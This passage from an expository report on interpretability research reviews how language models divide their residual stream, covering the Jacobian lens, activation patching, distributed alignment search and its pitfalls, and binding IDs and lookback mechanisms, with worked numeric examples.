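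The paper's title uses "subspaces" more loosely than we have defined it so far. One head's matrix has a rank of at most 128, but Feucht and colleagues found that 80 of them together cover all 4,096 dimensions. The lenses therefore shrink unwanted information without removing it. When the researchers kept only the 256 strongest directions of each lens, accuracy held up, so a much smaller subspace is enough for this arithmetic. But the same cut didn't hurt accuracy for the lens made from all heads either, so working with so few directions isn't specific to concept or token heads.

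The paper also doesn't report how much the two sets of 256 directions overlap. Its results support the claim that different heads in this model emphasise different information about a word when reading, but they don't establish that meaning and spelling are at right angles. The results also concern only properties of single words, and a model might store information about the wider context, such as who is speaking, differently.

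### Directions that many components read

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) started from the model's output instead of a group of heads. They looked for directions that make a model more likely to produce a particular word, either immediately or later in the text. Most of their experiments used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

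Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts from a matrix of derivatives (a Jacobian). For a residual stream vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, the matrix gives the effect of a small change on the final vector at the same position or any later one, $t'$. The researchers average it over positions and 1,000 passages of text:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

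$J_\ell$ is then multiplied by $W_U$, the matrix that turns a final vector into a score for every token. Each row of the product, $W_U J_\ell$, is a direction at layer $\ell$ for one token in the vocabulary. The averaging removes effects specific to one passage, so the "spider" direction, for instance, reflects a general tendency to mention spiders.

When Claude reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the "spider" direction is active in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing it with the "ant" direction changes the answer from 8 to 6. *J-Space* (2026), an independent article on Hugging Face, describes a small check of the readout on Google's Gemma 3 4B. The Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24 of 34. The logit lens, which applies the output matrix directly to a middle layer, showed "spider" only after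 layer 26.

These directions would be a shared part of the vector only if many components could read them. Gurnee and colleagues tested this in three ways.

For MLPs, the test was to pass single directions through the next MLP and measure the length of the output. In the middle layers, the MLP amplified Jacobian-lens directions about ten times as much as random ones. It amplified directions written by individual neurons in the layer below no more than random ones. The way the lens is made may partly explain this result. It is made from the average effect of a direction on later layers, so it will tend to favour directions that later layers amplify.

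They looked for attention heads whose matrix $W_O W_V$ passes these directions on strongly and keeps different words' directions distinct. The top 1% of heads in the middle layers did both better for these directions than the best heads did for several comparison sets, including the same directions after a random rotation, which preserves the angles between them. When the researchers switched off these "broadcast heads", 67% of the lens's top 25 words stayed in the top 25 at the most affected layers, compared with 86% when they switched off random heads from the same layers. The model's most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads. So these heads mainly carry information that the next token usually doesn't depend on.

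The third test checked whether different computations can use the same direction. The researchers replaced the "France" direction with the "China" direction in questions about a country's capital, language and continent, and the answers changed to match. Across 16 question types covering countries, months, animals and numbers, the exchange produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words, perhaps because the model handles small numbers elsewhere or because its directions for them don't match the lens's.

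### A division by use

The team calls the region these directions cover the "J-space" and defines it as the set of vectors that can be built from a small number of the directions, usually up to 25, with no negative weights. The number is limited because the vocabulary has more tokens than the vector has dimensions, and the directions together typically span the entire residual stream. The J-space isn't a subspace, since a subspace contains the sum of any two of its vectors, while the sum of two vectors in the J-space may need 50 directions and so fall outside it. Rotating the vector and cutting it into blocks, as in Huang and Hahn's definition, can't separate such a set from the rest.

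The division between the J-space and the rest of the vector also depends on what the model can do with information, such as naming it or reasoning from it, rather than on the kind of information. In one experiment, Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while it read the question that followed. Claude then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The model therefore uses information about the language in at least two ways, and only one depends on the J-space.

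This functional division is fairly sharp. For questions like the one about spiders, Gurnee and colleagues built a vector for the unspoken concept by averaging over prompts that implied the concept, without using the lens. They then split the vector into its J-space component, which accounted for roughly 10–15% of its variance, and the remainder. When they swapped in another concept's J-space component, the answer changed as expected in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder instead changed it in 28% of trials, or 6% when they prevented the change from spreading into the J-space. Because the smaller component had most of the effect on the answer, ranking parts by how much variance they explain can be misleading.

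The team raises some of these reservations itself. The lens can identify only concepts that are single tokens, so "blackmail" shows up as the fragment "black". The readout is also an unstructured list, so if it contained Alice, Bob, "tall" and "cool", it wouldn't show who was tall. The researchers think the model may organise these contents in ways the lens can't detect. They are also unsure whether the lack of readable content in the first third of the layers is a fact about the model or a failure of the lens.

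*J-Space* regards the causal evidence as serious but calls the selectivity "substantial but not really absolute", since removing more of the J-space, or removing it in later layers, can also damage coherence. It also summarises a commentary by Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory of a global workspace in the brain. They accept the comparison between the J-space and that workspace more readily than the team does, and see strong evidence that the J-space makes information available for flexible use. But they note that the J-space consists of sparse directions in shared units, whereas the brain's workspace has its own population of neurons. On either account, the J-space is a set of widely readable directions within a shared vector, which is compatible with superposition.

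### Separation by design

*The Dual-Stream Transformer* measures how much a model's predictions worsen when a division is imposed. In that model, attention updates a "token stream" and MLPs update a "context stream". Keeping the two separate raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, from 2.58 to 2.67, or about 3.5%. The abstract's figures of 2.5% and 8% are for further restricting how much the attention heads can mix their information in models that already have two streams. All these models were small, with fewer than 30 million parameters, and were trained on school materials.

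Even in this design, the separation applies more to writing than to reading. Values come from the token stream alone, but queries, keys and MLPs all read the sum of the two streams. Both streams have the full width of the vector and need not be orthogonal, so a component that reads the sum generally can't separate their contributions. The design limits the normalisation problem by normalising each head's slice of the vector separately.

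Both streams affect the predictions. Deleting the token stream after training raised the loss by 36%, and deleting the context stream raised it by 9.5%. Replacing the token stream with random word vectors raised the loss by 28%, less than deleting it did. The paper describes replacement as worse than deletion and concludes that the model needs the token stream's specific structure, but these numbers don't support that conclusion.

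None of this is evidence about ordinary models, because the two streams are built into the code and exist even before training. The extra loss may come from removing routes between components, so it doesn't show that ordinary models mix their information either. The stream names can also mislead, because attention writes what it copies from the surrounding text to the token stream, not directly to the context stream.

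## Intervening on a part to see whether the model uses it

A model's weights show which components can read a part of the vector, but not whether the answer to a particular prompt depends on it. To find that out, researchers change the part while the model runs and leave the rest of the vector alone:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{base}} + P\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

Here $h_{\text{base}}$ is the vector in the run they are changing, $h_{\text{source}}$ supplies the new content, and $P$ projects onto the part. Three common interventions use this formula. In the four-number example, take the topic as the part and Alice on cooking, (3, 1, 4, 0), as the starting point:

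- Removal uses zero as the source, as in the earlier test with new probes, but the researcher now looks at the model's own prediction. If it gets worse, the model was probably relying on the part.
- Restoration begins with a damaged run. Suppose nonsense words replace the recipe and the vector becomes (0, 1, 4, 0). The researcher copies (3, 1) back from the intact run. If the model predicts cooking words again, the part carries the information that was lost.
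- Transfer takes the part from a different text, as in the earlier patch with Bob's speaker part. With the topic part from a text on law, the model should continue as if Alice were talking about law.

Transfer is the most demanding test, because the hypothesis has to predict both the new answer and what stays the same. Removal is harder to interpret. If it has no effect, later attention heads may have copied the topic again from earlier tokens. If it has an effect, the cause may be the value (0, 0), which no topic has, rather than the missing information. Some researchers therefore replace the part with its average over many texts.

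### Three interventions on one subspace

In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used all three interventions on the same subspace. In their reverse dictionary task, the prompt gives examples such as "Small, buzzing insect ⇒ bee", then a new description, and the model has to supply the word. Llama-3.1 70B, their main model, was right 75% of the time after one example and 88% after 24.

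The search for the subspace compared the vectors at the last token of many descriptions across the middle and late layers. It kept the directions along which the concepts were arranged in the same way from layer to layer. It used only the vectors, not the effect of any intervention.

For restoration, they corrupted one element of a prompt with 24 examples and then put back the subspace at the last token, one layer at a time:

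| Corrupted element | Layer with the best recovery | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions in the examples | About 40 of 80 | 90.9% |
| Words in the examples | About 40 | 87.8% |
| The description to be named | About 42 | 98.2% |

The percentages refer to the logarithm of the right word's probability, so a recovery of 90% can still leave the right word much less probable than it was before the corruption. If corruption lowers the logarithm from −0.1 to −5.1 and the patch raises it to −0.6, the recovery is 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. The probability itself falls from 90% to 0.6% and then rises to 55%.

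Removal had its largest effects around layers 44–45 and 77–78, where it cut the probability to less than 37% of its original value (a drop of more than 1 in the logarithm). Performance didn't collapse, though, and Xu and colleagues infer that the model has other routes to the answer. When they instead kept only the subspace and deleted everything else, performance stayed close to normal except in the last layers. Removal did less damage when the prompt contained more examples. They interpret this, together with the good results from keeping only the subspace, as a sign that the model relies on the subspace more robustly. But the weaker effect of removal could equally mean that the model had more ways to recover what was missing.

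The transfer test started with the difference between two concepts, such as "bee" and "clock", within the subspace under one set of examples. This difference was rotated to fit the subspace under a different set of examples, then added to the vector for "clock" there. The rotation was derived from one group of concepts and tested on others. At layer 44, the transfer shifted the log odds between the two words by 17.1, which multiplies the odds by more than 20 million. This was close to the result of a patch within a single set of examples.

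Xu and colleagues also restored single attention heads. With corrupted examples, most of the heads that mattered were in layers 17 to 40, and before layer 38 they attended mainly to the examples. These heads also wrote more strongly into the subspace than other heads did.

In all three interventions, random subspaces with the same number of dimensions had much weaker effects. This is good evidence that the model uses the subspace, at least in the larger models, since the effects were weaker in smaller ones. It isn't evidence that the subspace is a separate part for concepts, because the main experiments measured only whether the model gave the right word, not whether other information, such as the prompt's language, stayed the same after a transfer. The abstract listed for ICML 2026, *Emergent Structured Representations Support In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, calls it a "shared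 latent subspace" instead of a conceptual one, which fits the evidence better.

### Training a subspace to have the right effect

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead trains the subspace on the effect of the patch, starting from a hypothesis in the form of a small algorithm. For the earlier sentence in which Mary and John go to the store and John gives someone a drink, the algorithm might first work out whether the repeated name came first or second, then output the other name. DAS can look for the part that records the position of the repeated name:

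1. Pair each sentence with one in which the position is different.
2. Use the algorithm to work out what the answer should be if only the position changed. In the example, it changes from Mary to John.
3. Patch the current subspace from the second sentence into the first, and compare the model's output with the algorithm's answer.
4. Adjust the subspace by gradient descent to bring the two closer, without changing the model's weights, and repeat.

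The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the percentage of patched runs in which the model gives the answer the algorithm predicts. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) trained a single direction for the name's position in GPT-2. At the last token, the IIA was about 11% in the residual stream before layer 8, 48% in the output of that layer's attention module and 69% in the residual stream after it. Attention in layer 8 therefore seems to write much of the position information.

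IIA counts only changes in the final answer, so it can miss contributions that are too small to change the answer on their own. In layer 8, a direction trained on any single head had an IIA of 0%, although the heads together scored much higher. A high IIA can also overstate how much the model uses a direction, because DAS searches for a direction that changes the answer and can find one even if the model doesn't normally use it.

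### Activating a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this happens in a network with three hidden neurons. The input $x$ reaches the neurons with weights (1, 0, 1), so their values are $(x, 0, x)$. The output is the sum of these values with weights (0, 2, 1), which equals $x$. The signal passes through the third neuron. The first neuron also receives the input, but its output weight is 0, so Makelov et al. call it disconnected. The second neuron is dormant, meaning it would affect the output if it were active, but it is zero for every input.

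Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5:

| Patch | Neuron values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First neuron | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second neurons | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Diagonal direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching the whole plane of the first two neurons doesn't change the output, but patching only the diagonal direction in that plane changes it as much as patching the third neuron. This happens because the first neuron's value differs between the two inputs, and a patch along the diagonal adds half of that difference to the second neuron. A researcher who saw only the output could conclude that the network carries the signal along the diagonal.

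Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. They expected it inside MLPs, where 3,072 neurons feed into an output of 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the directions have no effect on the output. They used DAS to find a direction for the position of the repeated name in the layer 8 MLP, and another in the residual stream after that layer. The table gives the reduction in the model's preference for the right name, where 100% means that no preference remains on average:

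| Patch at the last token | Reduction in preference | Changed answers |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its disconnected component | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream direction without the component that the main name-copying heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

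Most of the MLP direction's effect depends on a component that can't affect the output by itself, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the right answer. Even with random weights, the MLP contains a direction with a stronger effect. The residual stream direction passes the same test. It also has a cosine similarity of about 0.78 with the direction to which the name-copying heads are most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

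They consider patches in the residual stream less prone to this illusion. They found no direction there that every later component ignores, and everything earlier components contribute at that token has to pass through the stream. This is reassuring because the claim about separate parts concerns the residual stream, but a patch there could still mislead in other ways.

### The reply to Makelov and colleagues

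Wu and colleagues object to the word "illusion". They argue that researchers should study the directions in which real inputs make the activations vary, and that these directions will usually include a component that the next layer ignores. Such a disconnected component is therefore a normal feature of a distributed representation.

They illustrate this with the third neuron, the network's real pathway. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a component that doesn't affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along the remainder raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the real pathway would fail the test.

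That result depends on the length of the remainder, which is about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues patch the subspace that the remainder spans, which is equivalent to stretching the remainder to length 1, and the output is then 5. According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling makes the discrepancy larger, but in this network it removes the discrepancy. However, the diagonal direction has the same remainder after rescaling, so it also passes the test with an output of 5. The test can't distinguish the two pathways here because the network's output depends on only one direction. The output of GPT-2's MLP depends on hundreds, so the test can be informative there. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in their small example, because rotating the hidden layer can exchange the roles of the two directions.

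The criticism of the experiments is stronger. Wu and colleagues regard an IIA of 4.2% as finding nothing, and say that their own work routinely finds much higher values, such as about 85% for the model Alpaca on a simple reasoning task. They also point out that the other measure can be high when behaviour hardly changes. If the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the model's preference for it shrinks by about half, but its answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a half-sized effect still matters because several components can contribute to one signal, and three such effects together would change the answer.

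Makelov and colleagues also trained directions in a larger GPT-2 to change facts, for example to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained and tested on the same single pair of facts. Such a direction only has to produce the other answer, so it doesn't show where the model stores facts in general. This objection doesn't apply to the experiment with names, which tested directions on new names, objects and sentence templates.

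The two groups disagree more about how to describe the measurements than about the measurements themselves. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case as a discovery about latent causal structure, meaning what the network could do if something activated the direction. But the dormant pathway still doesn't explain how the model normally produces its answer.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

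In GPT-2's residual stream, patching one direction had more effect than patching the entire vector. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how this is possible.

Suppose a new input changes a two-number vector by $\Delta$ = (2, 1), and the output's sensitivity to those numbers, its gradient, is $w$ = (1, −1). Patching the whole vector changes the output by 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1. Patching only the first number changes it by 2, because it leaves out the change in the second number, which would have lowered the output by 1.

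For a patch along any direction $d$ of length 1, the effect is approximately

$$e(d) \approx (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$$

The approximation treats the gradient $w$ as constant over the change $\Delta$, so the effects along a full set of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole change. The effect along one direction can exceed that total only if the effects along the others add up to a negative number. The largest possible effect along one direction is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w \cdot \Delta + \lVert w \rVert \lVert \Delta \rVert)$, which is about 2.08 in this example.

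Patching one part of a vector may have a larger effect than patching the whole, and this excess may be real. If the first number stores the topic and the second the speaker, the model could use both, and they could push the output in opposite directions. But the patch itself can also create the excess. In an example from the paper, the input changes only the first number, so $\Delta$ = (1, 0), and the gradient is (1, 1). Patching the whole vector has an effect of 1, and so does patching only the first number. Patching along one direction between the two axes has an effect of 1.21, because it also moves the second number, which the input never changes.

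DAS usually minimises cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the probability of the desired answer rises, so it favours directions with large effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They began with the last vector before the output, where replacing the whole vector has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input. DAS exceeded that effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and its median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times as large, depending on the model. When they instead trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the whole input, the median difference was only 3%. Only the training objective had changed, so most of the excess must come from it.

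Testing on held-out inputs doesn't remove this excess. On one benchmark, DAS still exceeded the whole in 223 of the 224 cases where the test data contained a direction that could do so. However, the excess often disappeared when the test sentences used a different construction or template from the training sentences.

The effect of whole-state patching in the middle of the network isn't known in advance, so it was measured at each site. Across six small models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At 4,300 of the sites, DAS changed the output even though whole-state patching had no significant positive effect. Most of those changes were small, with a median 4% as large as the effect of replacing the entire input.

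Much of the excess effect came from changes in attention. In a film review with the verb "cherished", patching the whole vector at the verb in one middle layer produced 9% of the effect of replacing the input. Patching only the learned direction produced 86%, but this fell to 9% when the researchers held all later attention weights fixed. The patch had made the model attend more to the verb when producing its answer.

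Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend a check with three steps:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, alone and together with one other region of the sentence, and use the larger effect as the reference.
2. Report the learned effect as a multiple of the reference. If the ratio is clearly above one, don't count the excess as extra evidence about the site.
3. If the reference isn't clearly above zero, don't treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

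They also repeat the patch with attention held fixed, to see how much of the effect depends on it.

The check measures only the size of an effect, so it would miss the diagonal direction in the three-neuron network, which has exactly the same effect as the whole. It would also flag the residual stream direction in GPT-2, even though Makelov and colleagues give good evidence for it. Two real parts could also cancel each other, so that the whole appears to do nothing. Tanyel and Ayvaz reply that the output receives only the net effect. That is a good reason not to claim that the site strongly influences the answer, but the site could still contain separate parts.

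### Maps that can fit any hypothesis

DAS is limited to straight directions because it rotates the vector and exchanges some of the resulting coordinates. The theory behind it, causal abstraction, allows any reversible transformation in place of the rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that such transformations can perfectly match any network to any algorithm that gives the same answers on the inputs in question. Their other assumptions include that different inputs produce different hidden states and that the hidden states can produce every possible output.

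If every input produces a distinct vector, a flexible enough transformation can identify the input, calculate whatever variable the algorithm needs and give that variable its own coordinates. The transformation then computes what the network was hypothesized to compute. On the task with Mary and John, Sutter and colleagues reached an IIA of 100% with language models that had random weights. They also matched the algorithm to trained models too small to solve the task.

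The defence is to allow only linear transformations, and Sutter and colleagues agree that their proof doesn't apply then. The claim in this report already has that restriction, because its parts are subspaces. But the restriction assumes that the model stores the information linearly, which DAS can't test. If a linear search fails, switching to more flexible ones until one succeeds proves nothing, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility is too much. They found that simpler transformations were enough as the models were trained, so the complexity a match requires may itself be informative.

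The restriction also doesn't guarantee that a subspace reflects the network's own computation. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that Sutter and colleagues report linear matches with a higher IIA than the network's own accuracy. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the alignment may have partly learned the task.

### States the model never produces

A patch combines pieces of two runs, and the result may be a vector that no text would produce. In the four-number example, copying only the third number from Bob to Alice gives (3, 1, 0, 0), which has no speaker. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, Grant and colleagues (2026) distinguish harmless departures from the vectors that text produces, which lie in directions that don't affect behaviour, from "pernicious" ones, which activate hidden pathways.

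A patched state's distance from ordinary states doesn't show which kind it is. Every input to the three-neuron network gives a state on the line $(x, 0, x)$. The diagonal patch gives (3, 2, 1), which is 2.45 from that line, and the patch to the third neuron gives (1, 0, 5), which is farther away at 2.83. But the patch to the third neuron leaves each neuron with a value that some input would give it, and the output ignores the first neuron, which no longer matches the third. The diagonal patch sets the second neuron to 2, although it is 0 for every input, and the output depends on that neuron.

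Tanyel and Ayvaz note that patching a direction never moves the vector further than patching the whole vector does, but can still activate a hidden pathway, so the length of the change isn't a reliable sign of whether this has happened.

A test for separate parts often has to create unusual combinations. If Bob never talks about cooking in the training data, then putting the part that encodes him as the speaker into a cooking text creates a vector unlike those the model produced in training, even if the transfer is perfect. A failed test could mean that the parts aren't separate, or only that later layers never learned to handle the combination.

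### Controls for a careful test

To test a claim that one part of the vector holds the speaker, a researcher can compare patching that part with patching the whole vector. The expected result depends on how the two texts differ. If they differ only in speaker, patching the part should have nearly the same effect as patching the whole vector, and patching everything except the part should do little. If they also differ in topic, patching the whole vector will change both, while patching the part should change only the speaker, which tests whether the part is separate from topic. The benchmark RAVEL contains pairs of this second kind, and whole-vector patching is expected to fail on them because it changes attributes that should stay the same.

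Random subspaces should match the part in size and, as with overlap scores, in how much they vary across the texts. For a subspace trained with DAS, random directions are too weak a comparison because they haven't been optimised. It is fairer to compare it with a second subspace trained by the same procedure, either in a network with random weights or on arbitrary labels. The benchmark paper CausalGym reports that DAS finds effects even in a newly initialised model.

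Held-out inputs should include new speakers, topics and sentence structures. New examples from the same template show only that the subspace isn't overfitted to particular texts.

The last control is to check that the patched vector is one the model could produce. If the researcher has taken a vector from a text in which Alice talks about cooking and replaced its speaker part with Bob's, they can collect vectors from real texts in which Bob talks about cooking. The patched vector should lie about as close to these vectors as they lie to one another. A small change can have a large effect on later components while barely changing the overall distance, so the researcher should also compare how those components respond to the patched and real vectors, such as which positions the attention heads attend to and how strongly the MLP neurons activate.

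## Tracing how attention finds what belongs to what

Patching can show that an answer depends on some part of a vector, but not how the information got there or how the model finds it again. Researchers have traced this for texts such as "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M. Box Z contains the", where the next word should be "coffee". To answer, the model has to keep track of which object is in which box, which researchers call binding. Storing only the objects and the boxes isn't enough, because these would be the same if the coffee and the stone were swapped.

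An attention head at the last token must read from "coffee", not "stone", so the vectors at those two tokens must differ in some way that corresponds to the boxes. The model can mark the coffee as the first object and Z as the first box, and later find the object whose mark matches that of the box in the question. It can't simply store the letter Z at "coffee", because "coffee" comes before "Z" and attention can't read from later tokens.

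### A tag for each pair

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, propose that models give each pair an abstract tag, which they call a binding ID. If entity $e$ and attribute $a$ form pair number $k$, the vectors at their tokens are

$$\text{entity: } f_E(e) + b_E(k) \qquad\qquad \text{attribute: } f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

The first term in each sum is the content and the second is the tag. The tag depends only on the pair's number, not on what is in the pair.

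The four-number example shows how a head could use this. Suppose the vector is (3, 1, 4, 0) at "coffee" and (1, 3, 0, 2) at "stone", where the first two numbers hold the content and the last two hold the tag, (4, 0) for the first pair and (0, 2) for the second. Suppose also that the head's keys keep only the tag and its values keep only the content. With the query (4, 0), "coffee" scores 16 and "stone" scores 0, so the head copies (3, 1). If the two tags are swapped, the same query makes the head copy (1, 3), the content for "stone".

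Feng and Steinhardt derived two predictions and tested them mainly on LLaMA-30B. In their tests, two people live in the capitals of two countries, for example Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and the model has to name the city where one of them lives.

The first prediction is factorizability, meaning that a researcher can replace an attribute without changing its binding. One test is to replace the vectors at "France" with those at "Italy" from a text about Carol, who also comes first in her text. If the Italy vectors contain only the country and the tag for the first pair, the model should place Alice in Rome. If they contained Carol's name, a question about Alice would have no match.

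Feng and Steinhardt replaced the first country's vectors at every layer and held the vectors of later tokens in the text fixed, so that the change couldn't spread through them. The model then matched the first person to the new country, while its answers about the second person stayed the same. When they replaced both the first name and the first country, the model answered questions about the new name with the new city. When asked about the old name, it gave all the candidate answers about equal probability.

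The second prediction is position independence. If the model matches tags, the tokens' positions in the text shouldn't matter. LLaMA adds positional information to queries and keys inside each attention module, so a researcher can leave a vector unchanged and make the heads treat it as if it were elsewhere in the text. Swapping the apparent positions of the two names had almost no effect. Moving a country to a later position made it somewhat more likely as an answer, whichever person the question was about. The model can't use such a bias to work out who lives where, so the two researchers reasonably correct for it.

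### Exchanging the tags alone

Those tests moved whole vectors. To isolate the tag, Feng and Steinhardt averaged the vectors at the first country over 500 texts, did the same for the second country, and took the difference. Any country can come first or second, so the content cancels out and the difference between the tags remains. They added it to the first country's vectors and subtracted it from the second's, which should exchange the tags. They did the same with the names:

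| Question about | No change | Countries' tags exchanged | Names' tags exchanged | Both exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 99% | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| Second person | 100% | 3% | 1% | 99% |

The percentages show how often the model's answers were correct according to the original text. An edit that only confused the model would leave accuracy near 50%, but here the model almost always named the other person's city. The last column is even better evidence, because each edit alone makes the answers wrong, while both together restore the correct ones, which wouldn't happen if the edits were just damaging the model. Random vectors of the same length had no effect.

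The tags also work outside the task they come from. In texts with three people, the researchers replaced the differences between the tags with differences estimated from other tasks. Accuracy was 80% with tags from sentences about favourite foods and 71% with tags from sentences about coloured shapes, compared with 88% for the task's own tags and about 30% with none. Tags from sentences that listed all the names before all the countries gave 87%, so the tag doesn't depend on the two words sharing a clause. Exchanging tags worked in both model families tested, LLaMA and Pythia, and worked better in larger models.

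Models do not use such tags to bind information in every task. When a text listed multiple-choice options such as "A: Negative" before the question, the model Tulu-13B seemed to store the letter and the option together. Feng and Steinhardt swapped the letters in a second text, then copied its vectors at "ative", the end of "Negative", and at the space after it into the model's run on the first text. This almost completely switched the answers. If the model had relied on tags, the answers should not have changed, because the two tokens and the option's place in the list are the same in both texts.

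### The tag follows the order of appearance

The experiments with countries don't establish whether the tag records that two things belong together or is just a count. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) gave Llama2-7B texts with seven objects in seven boxes, followed by a question about one box. They collected the vector at the box's letter in the question and applied PCA. At layer 8, the first component sorted the vectors by the order in which the boxes appeared in the text, regardless of their letters. They call this information the ordering ID.

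Moving the vector along that direction moves the answer down the list. In one text the objects were, in order, coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat, and the question was about the first box. Steps of increasing size changed the answer as follows:

| Steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | coffee | stone | map | map | string | watch | meat |

The map appears twice and the coat is missing. Dai and colleagues explain that each position in the list covers a stretch of the line, so a step of fixed size can land in the same stretch again or skip one.

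Later boxes have higher token positions, so the direction might encode position instead of order. To separate the two, the researchers repeated earlier sentences so that, for example, the second box in one text had the same token position as the third box in another. The vectors still lined up by order. The researchers also put filler words before the list to move every box to a later position. Where the vectors fell along the direction barely correlated with the length of the filler.

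Another test used texts that mentioned an apple and a box separately, without saying that one was inside the other. The correlation between the values for objects and boxes was only slightly weaker than before. This direction therefore mainly records order, and the model can use it for binding because the first object happens to be in the first box in the ordinary texts. A researcher who had tested only those texts might have given the direction the overly specific label "what is in which box".

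Dai and colleagues analysed only vectors in the question. They acknowledge that they did not find what writes the ordering ID or which components use it.

### Looking back for the answer

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, follow such tags from the story to the answer. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The question is what Bob believes the bottle contains. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, they found a recurring pattern that they call a lookback:

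1. The tokens "Bob" and "bottle" receive ordering IDs, "first character" and "first container". These are the source reference.
2. Attention copies both IDs to the token "beer", where they serve as an address. The same vector also holds a payload, which is information that the model may need later. Here the payload is another ordering ID, "first drink".
3. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, attention brings a second copy of their IDs to the last token. This copy is the pointer.
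4. An attention head at the last token turns the pointer into a query, and the addresses at the two drinks into keys. The pointer matches the address at "beer", so the head attends to that token.
5. The head's value and output matrices copy the payload to the last token.

The last token now holds the ID "first drink", but not yet the word "beer". A second lookback uses that ID as its pointer, finds the same ID at the token "beer" and copies the word.

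The team located each piece by patching one layer at a time:

| Information | Token that holds it | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| IDs of character and container | The character and the container | 20–34 |
| Address and payload | The drink | 33–38 |
| ID of the right drink | The last token | 34–52 |
| The right drink itself | The last token | After 56 |

The evidence for the third row comes from a patch that produced an unexpected answer. In the original story, the right answer was "coffee", the second drink. In the other story, the characters came in the opposite order and the drinks were new, so the right answer was "tea", the first drink. When Prakash and colleagues patched the last token after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. When they patched it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is the right answer in neither story. The patch had carried over "first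 drink", and the first drink in the original story was beer.

Another experiment tested whether the address and the pointer come from the same source. The researchers replaced the vectors at the character and container tokens with vectors from a story that mentions them in the opposite order. If the address and the pointer share a source, letting the model compute everything else as usual should change both so that they still match, and the answer should stay the same. Holding the vectors at the drink tokens fixed should change only the pointer, and the answer should switch to the other drink. The answer switched when the researchers held the drink vectors fixed and did not switch reliably otherwise.

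A third lookback handles stories in which one character can see the other. The team took a story in which the right answer was "unknown" because the character had seen nothing, and patched in vectors from a story where the character had watched. In layers 10 to 23, patching the sentence about who can see whom made the model answer as if the character had watched. After layer 31, patching the question and answer tokens had the same effect. Between those ranges, only patching both worked, probably because one patch changes only the address and the other only the pointer. A researcher who patched one place at a time would have concluded that the model had lost the information in those layers.

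Prakash and colleagues also searched for the subspaces that hold each piece. They trained a mask to choose directions by the effect of patching them, so the search shares the weaknesses of DAS. But patching whole vectors gave similar results to patching the subspaces, so the account of where the information travels doesn't depend on the trained masks.

The study covers only models that do well on these stories, and only the stories that each model answered correctly. The researchers also report results for Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B. They call their evidence on BigToM, an existing dataset, preliminary because its stories can't be varied one element at a time.

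### Order becomes unreliable in long lists

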